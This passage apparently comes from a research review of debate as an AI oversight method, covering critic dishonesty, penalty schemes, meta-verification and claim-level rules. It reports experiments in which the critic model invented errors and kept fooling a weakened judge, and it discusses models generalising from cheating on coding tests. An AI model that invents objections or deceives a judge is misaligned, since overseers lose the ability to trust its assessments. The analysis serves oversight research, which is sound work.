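Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob doesn't need to be honest. After training, a developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Bob's task is to challenge that answer as hard as he can. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The protocol still works as intended if Bob lies, provided that Alice's first answers become correct and aligned.

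Some evidence supports them. In one test, both debaters had instructions to mislead the weakened judge. Bob invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. Alice soon ignored her instructions and solved the problems, reaching roughly the same peak accuracy as without them. In the July experiment, answers also improved while Bob's objections got worse.

Rejecting a right answer may also do less harm than accepting a wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

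But these rejections would affect long arguments most, because each step gives Bob another chance to raise doubt. If Bob has a 3% chance of making the judge doubt any given step, independently of the others, a correct argument with twenty steps fails about 46% of the time. Alice would learn to avoid long arguments even when they are right.

The second difficulty is that Bob and Alice are the same model. Kenton and colleagues see the main benefit of debate as preventing a model from picking up bad general habits when training rewards bad behaviour by mistake. A model rewarded for cheating on coding tests, for instance, might learn to act as if the ends justify the means. The same reasoning applies to a model rewarded for inventing quotations when it plays Bob. Developers can discard Bob's text, but Alice uses the same weights that were trained to write it. Separate models would avoid this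 but need twice the memory. The experiment measured accuracy in mathematics, so it doesn't show whether dishonesty learned as Bob spreads to other settings.

Third, false objections in mathematics can often be checked by calculation, but the researchers acknowledge that on questions of judgement they may be much harder to tell from sound ones. They list Bob's behaviour as perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work and want to reduce it.

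Rewarding Bob for honesty instead is not easy. In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to train him, and he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or tended not to change its verdict. Most real tasks also lack the answer key that such training requires.

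### Rules for objections

A length limit is the only remedy that these experiments tested thoroughly. It kept Bob from overwhelming the judge, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar accuracy. But it restricts good and bad objections equally, even though a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain and a false accusation can be made in ten. Bob can also still pack several alleged flaws into one critique. Requiring him to name a single flaw would address that directly, just as Alice is required to name one alternative when she defends an "or".

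The July experiment's researchers suggested a large penalty for Bob if Alice can show that his objection is spurious. Suppose a successful objection earns him 1 point and conceding earns nothing. If a false objection succeeds 30% of the time and Alice exposes it 60% of the time, Bob does worse on average by raising it than by conceding when the penalty is above 0.3/0.6, or half a point. The penalty also mustn't deter sound objections. If these succeed 80% of the time and the judge wrongly calls them spurious 10% of the time, it has to stay below 0.8/0.1, or 8 points.

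This leaves a wide range of penalties that would work, but only because the judge can usually tell sound objections from false ones. If both kinds succeed equally often, and the judge calls them spurious equally often, any penalty that deters the false ones also deters the sound ones. Alice would also have a reason to call every objection spurious. The penalty is therefore least useful when the judge can't tell sound objections from false ones, which is the problem that made it seem necessary.

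The same researchers proposed simultaneous final statements, but Bob could still save an unsupported accusation for the end. Giving Alice the last word instead is also risky, because on the Lean proofs her reply seems to have persuaded the judge to drop valid objections.

Another option is to have a second critic check the first. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that looks for errors in them. The paper reports that adding "meta-verification", a check on the verifier's own criticisms, greatly reduced the number of nonexistent errors the verifier flagged.

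*EnGRICH* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that write a critique before giving a score. One model learns from a small set of human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a particular response should cover. Another then checks whether the reward model's critique is correct and covers those points. The reward model is rewarded for the quality of its critique as well as for its verdict, and the method extends to examples that have no human critique.

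Neither system is a debate, because neither has an opponent who is rewarded when the judge rejects a correct answer. In a debate, Bob would train against both the second critic and the judge, and could learn to fool both. A second critic could still help with compound objections, because checking each point separately can distinguish a real flaw from the false ones listed beside it. It could also have noticed that 5 was the right number of steps and that the formula was still wrong.

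### Training with and without claim-level rules

None of these experiments trained the same debaters with and without a rule that confines the debate to one disputed claim. The gains from debate in mathematics and programming came from free-form critiques, so they don't show whether recursion, cross-examination or a limit on sensitivity would add anything.

In Google DeepMind's closest test, Kenton and colleagues made Alice write her solution as short numbered steps, hoping the judge would find these easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions, and she eventually fooled the judge more badly. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The test also had no Bob, so it left out a possible benefit of splitting up an argument, which is that an opponent can pick out the false step.

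Guan and Hou planned a more direct comparison of two claim-level rules, one in which Bob gives probabilities and an older one in which he picks a subclaim to attack. Their paper describes the version with the older rule but gives no results for it. The paper's other baseline is a single model that answers directly, without debate.

A proper test could keep the models, problems and word limits of the DeepMind experiment and change only how Bob's critique affects the verdict. In one version, the judge would read the critique and decide whether the final answer was right, as in the original experiment. In the other, Bob would name one numbered step, and the verdict would depend on that step alone. The second version might penalize correct answers that contain a harmless slip, so the test would have to count those separately. Arcadia Alignment lists protocols that reward splitting a problem into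 simpler subclaims among the designs it most wants to try next.
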